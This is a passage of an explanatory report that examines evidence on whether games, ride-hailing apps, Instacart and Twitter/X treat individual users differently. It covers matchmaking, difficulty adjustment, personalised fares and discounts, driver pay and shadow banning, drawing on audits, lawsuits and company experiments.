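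Korea's game-rating body has since addressed changing odds in a standard summarised by the law firm Yoon & Yang. The body asks publishers to disclose the rule if the odds change by a fixed rule, and to show the current probability if the odds depend on the individual user. To check odds that depend on the user, a player would have to record the displayed probability at every attempt, because pooling results from different players would mix different odds.

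### What Activision's experiment showed

In multiplayer games, the dispute is often about which opponents players face. Activision's shooting game series Call of Duty matches players partly by skill. Many skilled players complain that this denies them easy games and makes every match exhausting. Activision long stayed out of the argument, PC Gamer reports, but in 2024 it began publishing papers on how the system works.

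Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) confirms that skill affects matchmaking, though less than connection quality and waiting time. The company calculates skill by comparing each player's performance with that of everyone else in the match. To form a match, it looks for groups of players with similar average skill and tries to limit the gap between the best and worst players. It relaxes both requirements the longer someone waits. It then divides the players into two teams with total skill as equal as possible.

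In early 2024 Activision ran an A/B test in *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III*. It loosened matchmaking's skill limits, without removing them, for half the players in North America and kept the usual settings for the other half. Activision did not tell players about the test, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024).

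After a month, Activision divided players into ten equal groups by skill and compared the two versions. With looser matching, significantly fewer players in the bottom 90 percent returned within 14 days, while more of the top 10 percent did. Quitting mid-match rose for 80 percent of players and fell meaningfully only for the top 10 percent. Blowouts, which Activision defines as wins by more than 30 points in a common team mode, became more common in every group. The weakest 20 to 30 percent of players made fewer kills per minute, the top 10 percent made more, and the rest did not change significantly.

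A test of tighter matching had roughly the opposite results. Quitting fell for 90 percent of players, but highly skilled players had a worse time, and the company did not adopt the change.

The best players' complaint is therefore partly right, since Activision's own records show that matching by skill makes the game harder for them. This part of the paper is fairly credible because it supports the company's critics. The experiment was an A/B test, so it is also good evidence that the matching is the cause.

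But the rest calls for caution. Activision grouped players by their average skill during the test, but the test changed whom they played against and may have changed their skill scores too, so players in the same skill group under the two settings might not have been fully comparable. Friends assigned to different versions could also play together, which would blur the difference between the versions. Activision acknowledges this mixing and says the effect on returning players may look small. It published charts, but no match records that outsiders could use to repeat the analysis.

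The paper's strongest warning is Activision's forecast that the number of players would fall rapidly within months if it removed skill from matchmaking completely. Activision argues that if weak players leave, average players become the new weak players and leave in turn, until even the best have nobody to play with. A month-long test of looser limits could not show whether that would happen or whether the losses would level off.

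The company also treats players staying and returning as evidence that they are having fun. It says that quitting is associated with lower ratings in player surveys, which is some support, but people can keep playing for reasons other than enjoyment. *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing*, an announcement from INFORMS, an association of operations researchers, describes a study that treats fairness and engagement as different goals. An evenly matched player still loses about half the time, and a run of losses may drive them away. A publisher that wanted only to keep people playing might therefore set up uneven matches at chosen moments.

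The paper also doesn't rule out the theory that Activision matches people in ways that sell items. In 2017 the company received a patent on a system that could, for example, match a novice with an expert who used a weapon the novice might then want to buy. Activision said at the time that no game used the system. The 2024 paper doesn't list purchases among the matchmaking factors, but players have to trust the company that the list is complete.

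### "Momentum" in EA's football games

Some players have a similar theory about sports games published by Electronic Arts (EA). In the games' Ultimate Team modes, people build a squad of athletes, partly by buying packs with random contents, and play against each other. Many players of FIFA, EA's football series, believe that the game secretly makes one side's athletes slower or clumsier to help the other side, which they call "momentum" or "scripting".

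Three players sued EA in a federal court in California in November 2020, alleging that it had secretly adjusted the difficulty of its FIFA, Madden (American football) and NHL (ice hockey) games since at least 2017. According to the complaint, quoted in PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers*, the adjustments made players think their teams were worse than they were, so they bought more packs, but the better athletes they got improved their teams less than expected, and the cycle continued.

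EA did have technology for changing a game's difficulty. In 2017, Su Xue and four other EA researchers published *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games*. EA's patent on dynamic difficulty adjustment, granted in 2018, describes using players' records to predict how long they will keep playing and then changing the difficulty, in some versions without players being able to notice.

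Their method treats a game as a series of levels. After each attempt, a player moves to the next level, tries again or quits for good. The probability of quitting depends on the level, how many times the player has already tried it, and whether they have just won or lost. The system sets the difficulty of each attempt to maximise the expected total number of rounds the person plays. It might make a level easier for someone who is about to quit in frustration, or harder for someone who would otherwise finish the game too soon.

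Xue and colleagues tested the method in a mobile puzzle game, where they could vary the difficulty by choosing the random numbers that set up the board. They reported that engagement rose by up to 9 percent, with a neutral effect on revenue. They also wrote that EA had used the system in several games, so the plaintiffs were right that the technology was more than an idea. But a single-player puzzle is very different from an online football match, where helping one player harms another. Their stated aim was also to keep people playing, and the revenue result doesn't support the theory about selling packs.

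The patent is weak evidence for the same reason. Large firms patent many inventions they never put into a particular product, so EA might well have held this patent whether or not FIFA used the invention.

The plaintiffs voluntarily dismissed their case on 11 February 2021. EA said in *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* that it had given them detailed technical information and access to its engineers, and that this confirmed Ultimate Team had no difficulty adjustment or scripting. It also said that the patented technology "never was in FIFA, Madden or NHL, and never will be".

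The plaintiffs' decision to drop the lawsuit is evidence in EA's favour, because they and their lawyers stood to gain from continuing and had seen more than the public had. EA's denial is also specific enough that a former employee or a leaked document could disprove it. But no court examined the evidence, and people drop lawsuits for other reasons, such as cost and the difficulty of proving damages.

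The technical information stayed private, so the public has mostly EA's account of what the plaintiffs learned. The public doesn't know whether the plaintiffs' side inspected the code or relied on engineers' explanations, which versions of the games they asked about, or whether they saw the settings on EA's servers. Outsiders also couldn't check that EA's description matched the software people were playing.

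Players could test part of the theory with a sock-puppet audit. They might use the same squad on two sets of accounts, one that bought packs and one that didn't, and compare win rates. If the handicap cut the win rate from 50 to 45 percent, the audit would need about 1,560 matches on each set to detect it with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. At 15 minutes a match, that is 780 hours of play in total. The players would also have to be equally skilled and not know which kind of account they were using.

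Momentum within a match would be harder still to test. A team that has just conceded a goal may attack more because its human player has changed tactics, and tired athletes or a slow connection can make the controls feel sluggish. An investigator couldn't separate these causes from a hidden adjustment using match results alone. They would also need a record of the chance of success the game gave each pass and shot, which EA's players don't have.

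## Do ride-hailing apps set fares and pay person by person?

Uber and Lyft acknowledge using personal data to decide which riders get discounts, so the final price of a ride can depend on who orders it. Both deny that personal data affects the fare before discounts. Outsiders have repeatedly found the apps quoting people different fares for the same trip at nearly the same time, but they haven't shown that personal data was the reason. Drivers' records show that Uber's cut varies widely from trip to trip, but not whether Uber would offer two drivers different pay for the same trip.

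### The low-battery rumour

The best-known accusation is that Uber charges more when a phone's battery is low. It goes back to a 2016 radio interview with Keith Chen, then Uber's head of economic research. Chen said that when Uber raised fares during high demand, known as surge pricing, a customer's battery level was "one of the strongest predictors" of whether they would accept the higher fare or wait for it to fall, according to The New Daily (2016). He explained that people with 5 percent left worry about getting home, but said Uber absolutely did not use this to its advantage.

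Chen's remark showed that Uber could read the battery level and had studied how it affected customers' choices. According to the blog Live and Let's Fly, the app needed the reading to switch to a power-saving mode. Uber therefore had the means and a motive to charge customers more when their batteries were low, but that is not evidence that it did.

The Belgian newspaper Dernière Heure later requested the same ride across Brussels on two phones as a test. The fare was €16.60 on the phone with 84 percent charge and €17.56, about 6 percent more, on the one with 12 percent, according to The Brussels Times' *Uber fares allegedly linked to phone battery levels*. Uber replied that fares depended on supply and demand, not on the battery. Vice reports that Uber also said its app couldn't measure a phone's charge. That seems to contradict what Chen had said, unless the app had changed, so the denial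 is a little less convincing.

Uber more recently issued a broader denial in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026), saying that it does not use battery levels, phone models or other device information to set prices.

The closest thing to a contrary American test is in CBS News' *Traffic, distance and algorithms* (2026). Eight people in a Los Angeles conference room opened ride-hailing apps side by side and priced five trips. When their fares differed, the gap was often only a couple of cents. CBS wasn't testing the effect of battery charge and didn't report charge levels, but the eight phones are unlikely to have all had the same charge. The result is therefore weak evidence that fares don't rise steadily as the charge falls. It can't rule out higher fares for nearly empty phones, because the test may not have included any.

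### Why two phones cannot settle it

Two phones will often show different fares even if battery level has no effect. In its reply to *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026), an investigation by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, Uber said that more than 80 percent of the fares in the data it had seen were, before discounts, within 5 percent of the median for their route. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 percent roughly fits that figure. If fares in Brussels varied as much, the fares on two phones would differ by at least 6 percent nearly 30 percent of the time.

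When two fares differ by chance, the phone with less battery gets the higher one half the time. The direction of the gap in Brussels was therefore at most twice as likely if the rumour was true as if it was false. Someone who gave the rumour a 5 percent chance beforehand should now give it at most about 10 percent. The phones may also have differed in other ways, such as account history or reported location.

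A better test might use 20 Android phones of the same model in one place. Before each round, the testers would use a standard developer command to make ten phones, chosen at random, report a low battery charge and the other ten a high one. A script would then request the same trip on all 20 at the same moment and record the fare before and after any discount. Because the requests would be simultaneous, a change in demand would affect both groups alike. Each phone would report a low charge in some rounds and a high one in others, so differences between accounts would average out.

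If the standard deviation is 4 percent, 25 rounds would give the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent difference, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. A single round would probably be enough to detect the 6 percent gap seen in Brussels.

The testers should turn off each phone's power-saving mode, because it can slow the phone down, and Uber says that even the time an app takes to load can change the fare. Otherwise they might find a real link between battery and fare that nobody designed. They should also include busy periods, because Chen was talking about surge pricing, and long-used accounts, because Uber knows little about the owner of a new one. Nobody seems to have published a test like this.

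### The 2015 audit of surge pricing

Le Chen (not Keith Chen), Mislove and Wilson ran a much larger sock-puppet audit in *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (2015), varying location instead of battery level. They opened 43 Uber accounts and wrote a script that imitated the app. The script placed the accounts at false locations on a grid covering midtown Manhattan and later downtown San Francisco. Every five seconds, each account received the positions of the nearest cars, the expected wait and the surge multiplier (the number by which Uber multiplied the normal fare). The researchers collected about two weeks of data in each city and never ordered a ride.

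Before the main study, the researchers put all 43 accounts in the same place for an hour, and repeated this at several locations. The app always showed every account the same cars, wait times and multipliers. In quiet neighbourhoods at 4 a.m. the multiplier stayed at 1, so checking prices apparently did not raise them.

They found that Uber divided each city into areas and recalculated the multiplier for each area every five minutes, so two people a few metres apart across a boundary could get very different fares. Around Times Square, a customer could have found a lower multiplier within walking distance 10 to 20 percent of the time. Friends who compared phones across a boundary might well have suspected that Uber was setting fares person by person.

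In April 2015, accounts in the same area also began to see different multipliers at the same moment. An account's multiplier would typically change for 20 to 30 seconds while its neighbours' stayed the same. About 90 percent of these episodes affected a single account, and none affected more than five. They came at random times and always showed the multiplier from the previous five-minute interval, which was usually lower than the current one, though to a customer they would have looked just like personal pricing.

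In August 2015 the researchers gave their logs to Uber, whose engineers quickly traced the problem to a bug that sent out-of-date multipliers to random customers. This explanation is credible because it accounts for the match with the previous interval, which the researchers had found on their own. A scheme to exploit customers would also be unlikely to lower their fares most of the time. The effect was real, but Uber had not intended it and apparently hadn't known about it.

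The audit also addressed a rumour that the cars on Uber's map were fakes meant to make the service look busier. Chen, Mislove and Wilson found no sign of this in the two cities, where the cars came and went in the daily patterns expected of human drivers.

Uber disputed another of the audit's findings, that surge pricing attracted few extra drivers and that cars often left the areas where prices had risen. Luckerson (2015) reports in *Here's how you can avoid Uber surge pricing* that, according to a spokesperson, Uber's much more comprehensive data showed the opposite. Uber's data surely were more comprehensive, since the researchers couldn't follow individual drivers over time. But outsiders couldn't examine those data, whereas anyone could compare the bug explanation with what the researchers had already measured. According to the audit's project page, Uber's terms of service also prevented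 the researchers from publishing their own data.

### 174 riders and 29 prices

Around 2016, Uber and its main American competitor, Lyft, began replacing fixed rates and visible multipliers with a single fare that an algorithm calculates before the customer books. Outsiders now have to compare whole fares, which can differ for many more reasons.

Consumer Reports ran a crowdsourced audit with 174 volunteers in March and April 2026. Most of the testing was remote, with volunteers entering the same trip at about the same time and taking screenshots of the offers without booking. They covered 30 routes in 17 states, 15 routes on each app. In Portland, Oregon, volunteers also bought rides together in 12 tests.

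On each of the 30 remote routes, the prices formed at least two clusters that were 5 percent or more apart. The median gap between the lowest and highest price groups was 42.4 percent. On one route in Kansas City, 55 riders saw 29 different prices. In Portland, ten people who bought the same airport trip paid eight different prices.

Discounts accounted for much of the spread in the cases that Consumer Reports describes in detail. Eighteen volunteers recorded the price of an Uber trip in Phoenix at 5:47 p.m. Before discounts, they saw fares of roughly $55, $57, $58 and $60, a range of about 9 percent. Thirteen had promotions, and the final prices ran from $41.21 to $56.96, a range of 38 percent. On a Lyft trip in Atlanta, the fares before discounts were about $12.93 for one group and $14.99 for another, but after discounts one rider would have paid only $2.28.

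This helps explain how Uber could conclude from the same investigation that people had been offered roughly the same price. Uber's figure of 80 percent within 5 percent of the median covers fares before discounts and leaves out the fifth of fares furthest from the median. Consumer Reports compared the extremes, apparently after discounts. The gap between extremes also tends to grow with the number of riders. If fares before discounts varied randomly with a standard deviation of 4 percent, two riders would differ by about 4.5 percent on average, but the highest and lowest of 55 would differ by about 18 percent. Consumer Reports reduced this problem by comparing groups of similar prices instead of single fares, but it can't have removed it.

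### What else could have changed the fares

Consumer Reports acknowledged that it had not controlled for driver supply, traffic, routing, estimated arrival times, network delays or how precisely the apps located each rider. Outsiders usually can't see these factors. The volunteers also differed in whether their phone's location setting was on and whether they belonged to Uber One, Uber's membership scheme. Derek Kravitz, the reporter who led the work, described these differences in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Uber, Lyft, and Algorithmic Pricing* (2026).

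Uber's best objection is that its prices can change within seconds, while the volunteers generally priced a route within six minutes of one another. Screenshots from the same minute don't fully solve this, because Uber holds a quoted fare for a while as the customer decides. Two people could therefore request fares at different times and take their screenshots in the same minute.

Experts consulted by Consumer Reports answered Uber's argument that no two trips are comparable by pointing out that many riders had seen the same price. In New York, 17 of 29 volunteers got prices between $47.94 and $47.96. Keith Chen, now a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, said the data showed that a baseline price existed. This is a good answer to Uber, because fares set under different conditions would be unlikely to agree to within two cents.

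It doesn't explain why other people got a different price. If Lyft changed the price of the Atlanta trip once during the session, riders who asked before the change would form one cluster and those who asked after it another. A bug like the one in 2015, an A/B test, or a decision to charge certain kinds of customer more could also produce two clusters, and the screenshots would look the same in each case.

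Uber also blamed GPS errors, which can make two phones lying side by side seem up to 32 feet apart and may change the estimated route and pickup time. These errors could matter in Portland, but less in the remote tests, where volunteers presumably typed in the pickup address.

Lyft and Uber both suggested an "observer effect", in which dozens of people requesting the same trip may have looked like a rise in demand. Christo Wilson, who worked on the 2015 audit, doubted that a few dozen people could have had such a dramatic effect. His earlier finding that 43 accounts did not raise prices in quiet neighbourhoods partly supports him. However, Uber has since replaced its pricing system, and those accounts only watched a map, while the 2026 volunteers entered actual destinations.

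### What Uber's records corrected

Before publication, Consumer Reports gave Uber only part of its data. It removed identifying details because it wanted to protect the volunteers' privacy and because participating drivers could have lost their accounts. Uber complained that it couldn't match the results to its own records without request times and exact locations.

Kravitz told The Capitol Forum that after publication Uber identified all 174 volunteers, even though most of the tests involved no purchase. The records contained a few user errors, which Consumer Reports then removed. The correction lowered the median gap from about 50 percent to 42.4 percent and raised the share of discounts that appeared fake from nearly 11 percent to 12.4 percent. The corrected article also omits the original's opening example, in which one rider was quoted $94.96 and another $65.95 for the same Florida trip.

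The main finding survived a check by a company that wanted to discredit it, so it is now stronger evidence that the prices differed. Uber's records could probably also show why they differed, since they presumably include when each request arrived and what information the system used to price it. If Uber released those details for the 18 people in Phoenix, with their consent, an independent expert could check whether timing explained the four base fares.

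Without such details, the investigation showed only that people got different prices for what looked like the same ride, not that the companies used personal data to set base fares. Consumer Reports says it isn't disputing the companies' denials that they do this.

### Personal discounts and fake ones

Those denials cover only the fare before discounts. Both companies told Consumer Reports that they personalise promotions, for example to win back people who haven't used the app for a while. Neither gave a full list of the factors it uses. The distinction between fares and discounts matters little to riders, because someone quoted $60 and given $15 off pays the same as someone quoted $45. In this sense, the apps do set prices person by person.

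The companies' patents describe more intrusive possibilities. Lyft has patented a score for a customer's willingness to pay, and Uber's patents cover how quickly someone types an address and the angle at which they hold their phone. As with EA's patent on difficulty adjustment, these patents don't show that either company uses the inventions to set prices.

Consumer Reports also accused both apps of advertising discounts that weren't real. Uber offered one volunteer a ride for $65.95, next to a crossed-out price of $82.08 and a notice that fares were lower than usual. Another volunteer saw $65.95 with no discount, and 40 others saw prices within a few cents of it. For a short trip in Miami, 19 of the 24 riders promised a discount were offered fares within a dollar of the $14.95 offered to a rider who wasn't promised one.

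Uber replied that fares change constantly, so a real discount can bring one person's high fare down to what others are already paying. It said Consumer Reports had counted a discount as fake whenever the discounted fare was still above the median undiscounted fare for the route. If so, some of the discounts that Consumer Reports called fake may have been real but small. With a standard deviation of 4 percent in fares, a real 5 percent discount would fail this test about 9 percent of the time.

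That explanation doesn't work for Tessa. If her fare had really started at $82.08, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the discount to bring it within a few cents of what 41 other people saw. Uber also says that a crossed-out price under that banner shows what the trip usually costs and isn't meant to suggest a discount, which fits much better. Tessa's fare would then have been the ordinary one for that evening. The remaining dispute is about disclosure, because most shoppers would take a crossed-out price to mean a discount.

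### Instacart's price tests

Instacart, an American grocery-delivery app, is a useful comparison because the price of a tin of soup doesn't depend on traffic or nearby drivers. *Same Cart, Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) describes five experiments from September 2025 in which 437 volunteers added the same products from the same store to their online carts at the same time. Nearly three in four items had more than one price, according to PBS News' *Instacart ends program where users see different prices for the same item* (2025).

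After Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups published the results on 9 December, Instacart acknowledged that they came from price tests. Quartz reports that Instacart had let some retailers run these tests since 2023, using software from a company it had bought, and that it said only ten could do so. The tests were meant to show what customers would pay. On 22 December Instacart ended the tests, which it said had "missed the mark for some customers", according to PYMNTS's *Instacart Halts Algorithmic Price Testing Following Consumer Reports Study*.

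Teddy Downey, the executive editor of The Capitol Forum, said that Instacart's vehement reaction to the publication's earlier investigation had deterred the outlet from looking further.

The volunteers' screenshots established the effect, and Instacart's admission its cause and intent. But a price test can be an ordinary A/B test, which needs no personal data. Similar tests could explain some differences in ride fares. *FairFare* (2025), a project that pools American drivers' trip records, notes that Uber acknowledges on its website that it may test pricing in ways the site doesn't describe.

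### What drivers learned from Uber's records

Drivers in the UK used to know how much of each fare Uber kept, because it was a fixed 20 percent, later 25. In early 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing there, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. It also stopped showing drivers what passengers paid. Some drivers asked their passengers, until Uber banned this. One driver who earned £32 for a trip learned that the passenger had paid £64.

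In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) analyzed data donated by drivers. Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, helped 258 drivers use their legal right to obtain their records from Uber. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024 and included fares that Uber's app had hidden.

Uber sent more than 40 files per driver and no trip number to link payments with journeys, so the researchers matched them by time. From February 2022 until dynamic pricing began a year later, the field that had held the passenger's fare no longer did, which left no way to calculate Uber's share for that year.

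Under dynamic pricing, Uber's average share of the fare was still 25 percent, as the company had said, but the median rose to 29 percent. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, while on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. These loss-making trips pulled the average down.

Averaging Uber's percentage cut across trips can also understate its share of the total fares. Suppose Uber takes 15 percent of a £10 fare and 35 percent of a £40 fare. The average cut is 25 percent, but Uber keeps £15.50 of the £50, or 31 percent. Binns and colleagues found in the records that Uber took a larger share of more expensive trips. They estimate that the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 to £11.70. The earlier figure covers 2020 to early 2022, which includes the pandemic, and they don't describe either figure as adjusted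 for inflation.

The study also compared drivers' hourly pay, before costs such as fuel, in the years before and after dynamic pricing:

| Measure of hourly pay | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers, counting time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| All drivers, not counting that time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| The 114 drivers with records for both years | £18.52 | £17.07 | −8% |

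The first two rows, which are adjusted for inflation, suggest that most of the fall came from longer unpaid waits, not lower pay per trip. Drivers blamed the waits on Uber recruiting too many new drivers, which it could also have done under the old pricing system. Of the 114 drivers, 93 earned less per hour than before and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues say this group's drop was larger than the overall one, but the table shows the reverse. The most likely reason is that they did not adjust the group's figures for inflation.

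Drivers who sign up with a workers' rights group may have had more trouble with Uber than most, and 258 drivers are a small sample of about 100,000. The researchers also say they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay from the effects of changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. The evidence about Uber's share is stronger because the share used to be the same on every trip, so the new pricing system must have made it vary.

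Uber said it did not recognise the figures, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). It pointed out that UK drivers had earned over £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up from the same period a year earlier. But total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls, if there are more drivers or they work longer. Uber also said that drivers get a weekly breakdown of its share, but a weekly average doesn't show them on which trips Uber took half the fare.

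In the United States, even the average share of the fare that the companies keep is disputed. Consumer Reports compared riders' and drivers' receipts in Portland and calculated that the companies kept between 43 and 49.5 percent. Uber says its share is around 20 percent. Most of the disagreement is about whether to count insurance, which Uber says made up 31 percent of an average fare in California in December 2025. Uber also objected that the volunteers' drivers were waiting beside their passengers, so they earned almost nothing for travelling to the pickup. This criticism is fair, but a Princeton group that analysed other trips in Oregon got similar results, 44 percent for Uber and 52 percent for Lyft. *FairFare* found an average of 30 percent in records that go back to 2017.

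None of these figures shows whether Uber adjusts pay to the individual driver. Its chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", and mentioned using drivers' behaviour to do so. This is good evidence that Uber wants to tailor its offers, but tailoring could mean choosing which trips to show each driver or paying two drivers differently for the same trip.

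In the Oxford-led study, Binns and colleagues trained models to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 variables, such as distance, duration and time of day. They scored the models on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023, so what drivers had learned about pay no longer applied. But a model trained on trips from 2023 scored 0.89 on trips from 2024, which suggests that pay under the new system still depended mostly on the trip.

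That leaves some room for personal adjustments. If pay per trip had a standard deviation of £10, a model with that score would typically be wrong by about £3. To find out whether personal adjustments explain any of that error, researchers would need to compare what Uber offered different drivers for the same trip, but 258 drivers out of 100,000 would seldom have been offered the same trip.

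## Do recommender systems hide some users and promote others?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each person sees on a platform. It can't put every post first, so it always promotes some people over others. People dispute whether platforms hide users without telling them, favour one political side, or ignore requests to see less of something. Tests have confirmed several of these effects but have seldom shown what caused them. A related rumour, that phones listen to conversations to choose ads, has much less support.

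### Shadow banning on Twitter

Twitter users, like Instagram's influencers, complained of shadow banning, or secret limits on who sees their posts. In July 2018 Vice News reported that Twitter's search box was not suggesting the accounts of several prominent Republicans, even when people typed their names. Prominent Democrats appeared as normal. President Trump accused Twitter of shadow banning.

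*Twitter and Shadow Banning* (2018) quotes a post in which two Twitter executives replied to complaints by saying, "We do not shadow ban." They defined shadow banning as deliberately making someone's posts impossible for anyone else to find, and pointed out that people could always go to the author's profile. Most of the people complaining meant something broader. Under the executives' definition, Twitter could remove an account from search suggestions and push its posts far down the feed without shadow banning anyone.

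Twitter admitted that its effort to make trolls less visible had affected search suggestions. It had begun using "behavioural signals", such as whether an account often mentioned people who didn't follow it. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, told Congress that the system had hidden 600,000 accounts from the suggestions because of what their followers did, according to Lethbridge News Now (2018). Twitter said this was unintended and stopped using followers' behaviour in search suggestions.

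Such a fault could unintentionally hurt one party more. Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler told Greenberg (*Shadow banning*, 2018) that if extremist accounts interacted more with Republicans than with Democrats, the filter would be more likely to misclassify Republicans as trolls.

Twitter's own figures are consistent with this. Monje (2019), in *Testimony of Carlos Monje*, told a Senate subcommittee on Twitter's behalf that the fault had affected 53 American politicians' accounts. Ten belonged to Republican members of Congress, and Monje mentioned no Democratic members. Republicans held about 54 percent of the seats at the time. If party made no difference and the fault hit each account independently, the chance that all ten would be Republican was about 1 in 470. The real chance was higher because members of the same party share many followers, but people who noticed a partisan pattern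 had some basis for it.

Twitter also blamed bugs for some later restrictions. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, tested whether that was plausible. In April 2020 they checked more than 2.5 million profiles for three limits that outsiders could detect: absence from search suggestions, absence from search results, and hidden replies in conversations. In a random sample of users, 2.34 percent of accounts had at least one of these limits.

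The test of the bug explanation assumed that a bug would limit every account with the same probability, regardless of whom the account interacted with. In a group of 50 connected accounts, about one would then be limited, and the chance of finding ten or more would be roughly 1 in 5 million. Limited accounts instead clustered among people who interacted with one another, so a bug of this kind was very unlikely.

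But bugs don't have to be random. The 2018 fault worked through an account's connections, so it would also have produced clusters. A deliberate policy against a political group could produce them, and so could a fair rule against spam, because spammers often interact with each other. Le Merrer and colleagues therefore ruled out random bugs, but not every innocent explanation.

Users can run a small version of this test themselves. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a survey in which 42 percent of people who diagnosed their own shadow ban had checked their visibility from a second account, and 44 percent had relied on a drop in engagement. A drop in engagement is much weaker evidence because it can have ordinary causes. Checking from a second account gives good evidence when the first account is completely missing from search, but it can't help much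 with a feed, because nobody outside the firm knows how high the post should have ranked.

### What the internal documents showed

After buying Twitter in October 2022, Elon Musk gave selected journalists access to internal documents, which became known as the Twitter Files. In December one of the journalists, Bari Weiss, published evidence that staff had limited the visibility of entire accounts. Her examples included the conservative activist Charlie Kirk and the Stanford doctor Jay Bhattacharya, according to Axios's *Musk's second "Twitter Files" claims "secret blacklists"* (2022). Staff called this "visibility filtering", as Digital Planet's *How Elon Musk is changing what you see on Twitter* explains.

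These documents showed that Twitter had deliberately limited particular accounts, which a crawl of public profiles could not show. They revealed less about the general policy, because Twitter had long said that it might make rule-breakers less visible. But Axios notes that Twitter didn't always disclose when it had done so or who had decided. A user could therefore know that such limits existed without knowing that one applied to them.

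The documents are weak evidence of political bias because the journalists published selected examples. Suppose Twitter had limited 1,000 conservative accounts and 1,000 liberal ones for the same offences. Ten examples from the conservative group alone would look like persecution. To test for bias, an investigator would need a list of all the limited accounts, what each had done, and which similar accounts Twitter had left alone.

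Musk promised a tool that would tell users whether Twitter had shadow banned them and why. He also said he would limit the reach of more posts instead of removing them. *Revealing The Secret Power* (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2024) reports that Twitter, which Musk had renamed X, began to acknowledge limits on visibility in its terms of service in 2024.

Galeazzi and colleagues looked for limits on visibility in the view counts of more than 40 million posts about the war in Ukraine and the 2024 American election. They adjusted the counts for each author's popularity. Posts that linked to other websites typically got about an eighth of the visibility of other posts in the Ukraine data, and about a quarter in the election data. The political slant and reliability of the linked site made no difference. The researchers also did not find a systematic penalty against any viewpoint or community.

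Scores did differ greatly between individual accounts. Donald Trump's typical post scored about four times as high as Kamala Harris's, and the Kyiv Independent's typical post scored about 12 times as high as the Russian outlet RT's. These gaps could come from settings that favoured particular accounts or from readers sharing some accounts' posts more. Similarly, the link penalty could come from an X rule against links or from people reacting less to posts that send them elsewhere, since a system that rewards reactions would show those posts less.

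Either way, a campaigner who often links to news articles would lose much of their audience for a reason unrelated to their politics. If their opponents mostly posted jokes and pictures, the campaigner would see what looked like clear evidence of political bias.

### Twitter's own experiment on political tilt

Twitter also denied that its ranking favoured either side. In 2019 Monje testified that the company's data scientists had compared five weeks of tweets by members of Congress. After adjusting for followers and other factors, they found no significant difference in views between Democrats' and Republicans' tweets. To learn what ranking does, however, an analyst needs to know how many people would have seen the same tweets without it.

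In 2016, Twitter replaced its chronological feed with one ranked by machine learning, but randomly kept 1 percent of users on the old version as a control group. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with another 4 percent of users who had the ranked feed. Most of the researchers worked at Twitter.

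"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" defines amplification as the percentage by which ranking increased the chance that a user would see at least one tweet from a given group. If 1 percent of people with chronological feeds and 3 percent of people with ranked feeds saw a party's tweets, the party's amplification was 200 percent.

The data covered 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries from April to August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was largest in Canada, where amplification was 167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals. In Britain, it was 176 percent for the Conservatives and 112 percent for Labour. Germany had no significant difference. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones, contrary to a popular belief about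 recommender systems.

Huszár and colleagues found no link between party and amplification when they examined politicians one at a time. Ranking can still amplify one party more than another as a group, because politicians share audiences. Suppose there are two parties with two politicians each, and without ranking, both politicians in each party reach the same ten people. With ranking, every politician reaches 20 people, an amplification of 100 percent. If one party's politicians still reach the same people as each other, the party also reaches 20 people, so its amplification is 100 percent too. If the other party's politicians now reach entirely different people, that party reaches 40, an amplification of 300 percent.

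This makes Monje's denial partly defensible. Ranking may have treated individual Republicans and Democrats alike, and perhaps never used party as an input. But he also told the Senate that the platform "does not take sides", which people would reasonably have taken to mean that neither party got an advantage.

The experiment is strong evidence that the tilt existed, since Twitter assigned users at random and published a result that was awkward for the company. The groups weren't fully separate, because people with chronological feeds still saw tweets shared by people with ranked feeds, and this probably made the measured effect too small. Twitter also applied its limits on rule-breaking accounts to both groups, so a shadow ban would have cut an account's reach in both and might not have shown up.

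The comparison could not explain the tilt because it replaced the entire ranking system. That system predicted whether a person would like, share or reply to a tweet, using the tweet's topic, the person's history and many other signals. Conservative parties might have gained because their supporters reacted more, because they wrote in a style that got reactions, or because of a choice somebody made about the ranking. The amplification would look the same in each case. Twitter could have distinguished between these explanations with A/B tests that changed one part of the system at a time.

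### What happened after Twitter became X

The best later evidence comes from an experiment that Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran without X's help and reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. 4,965 people finished. Some participants also donated data through a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see in each feed. These posts gave the following averages.

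| Posts per 100 | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative content | 14.6 | 17.1 |
| Liberal content | 32.0 | 33.0 |
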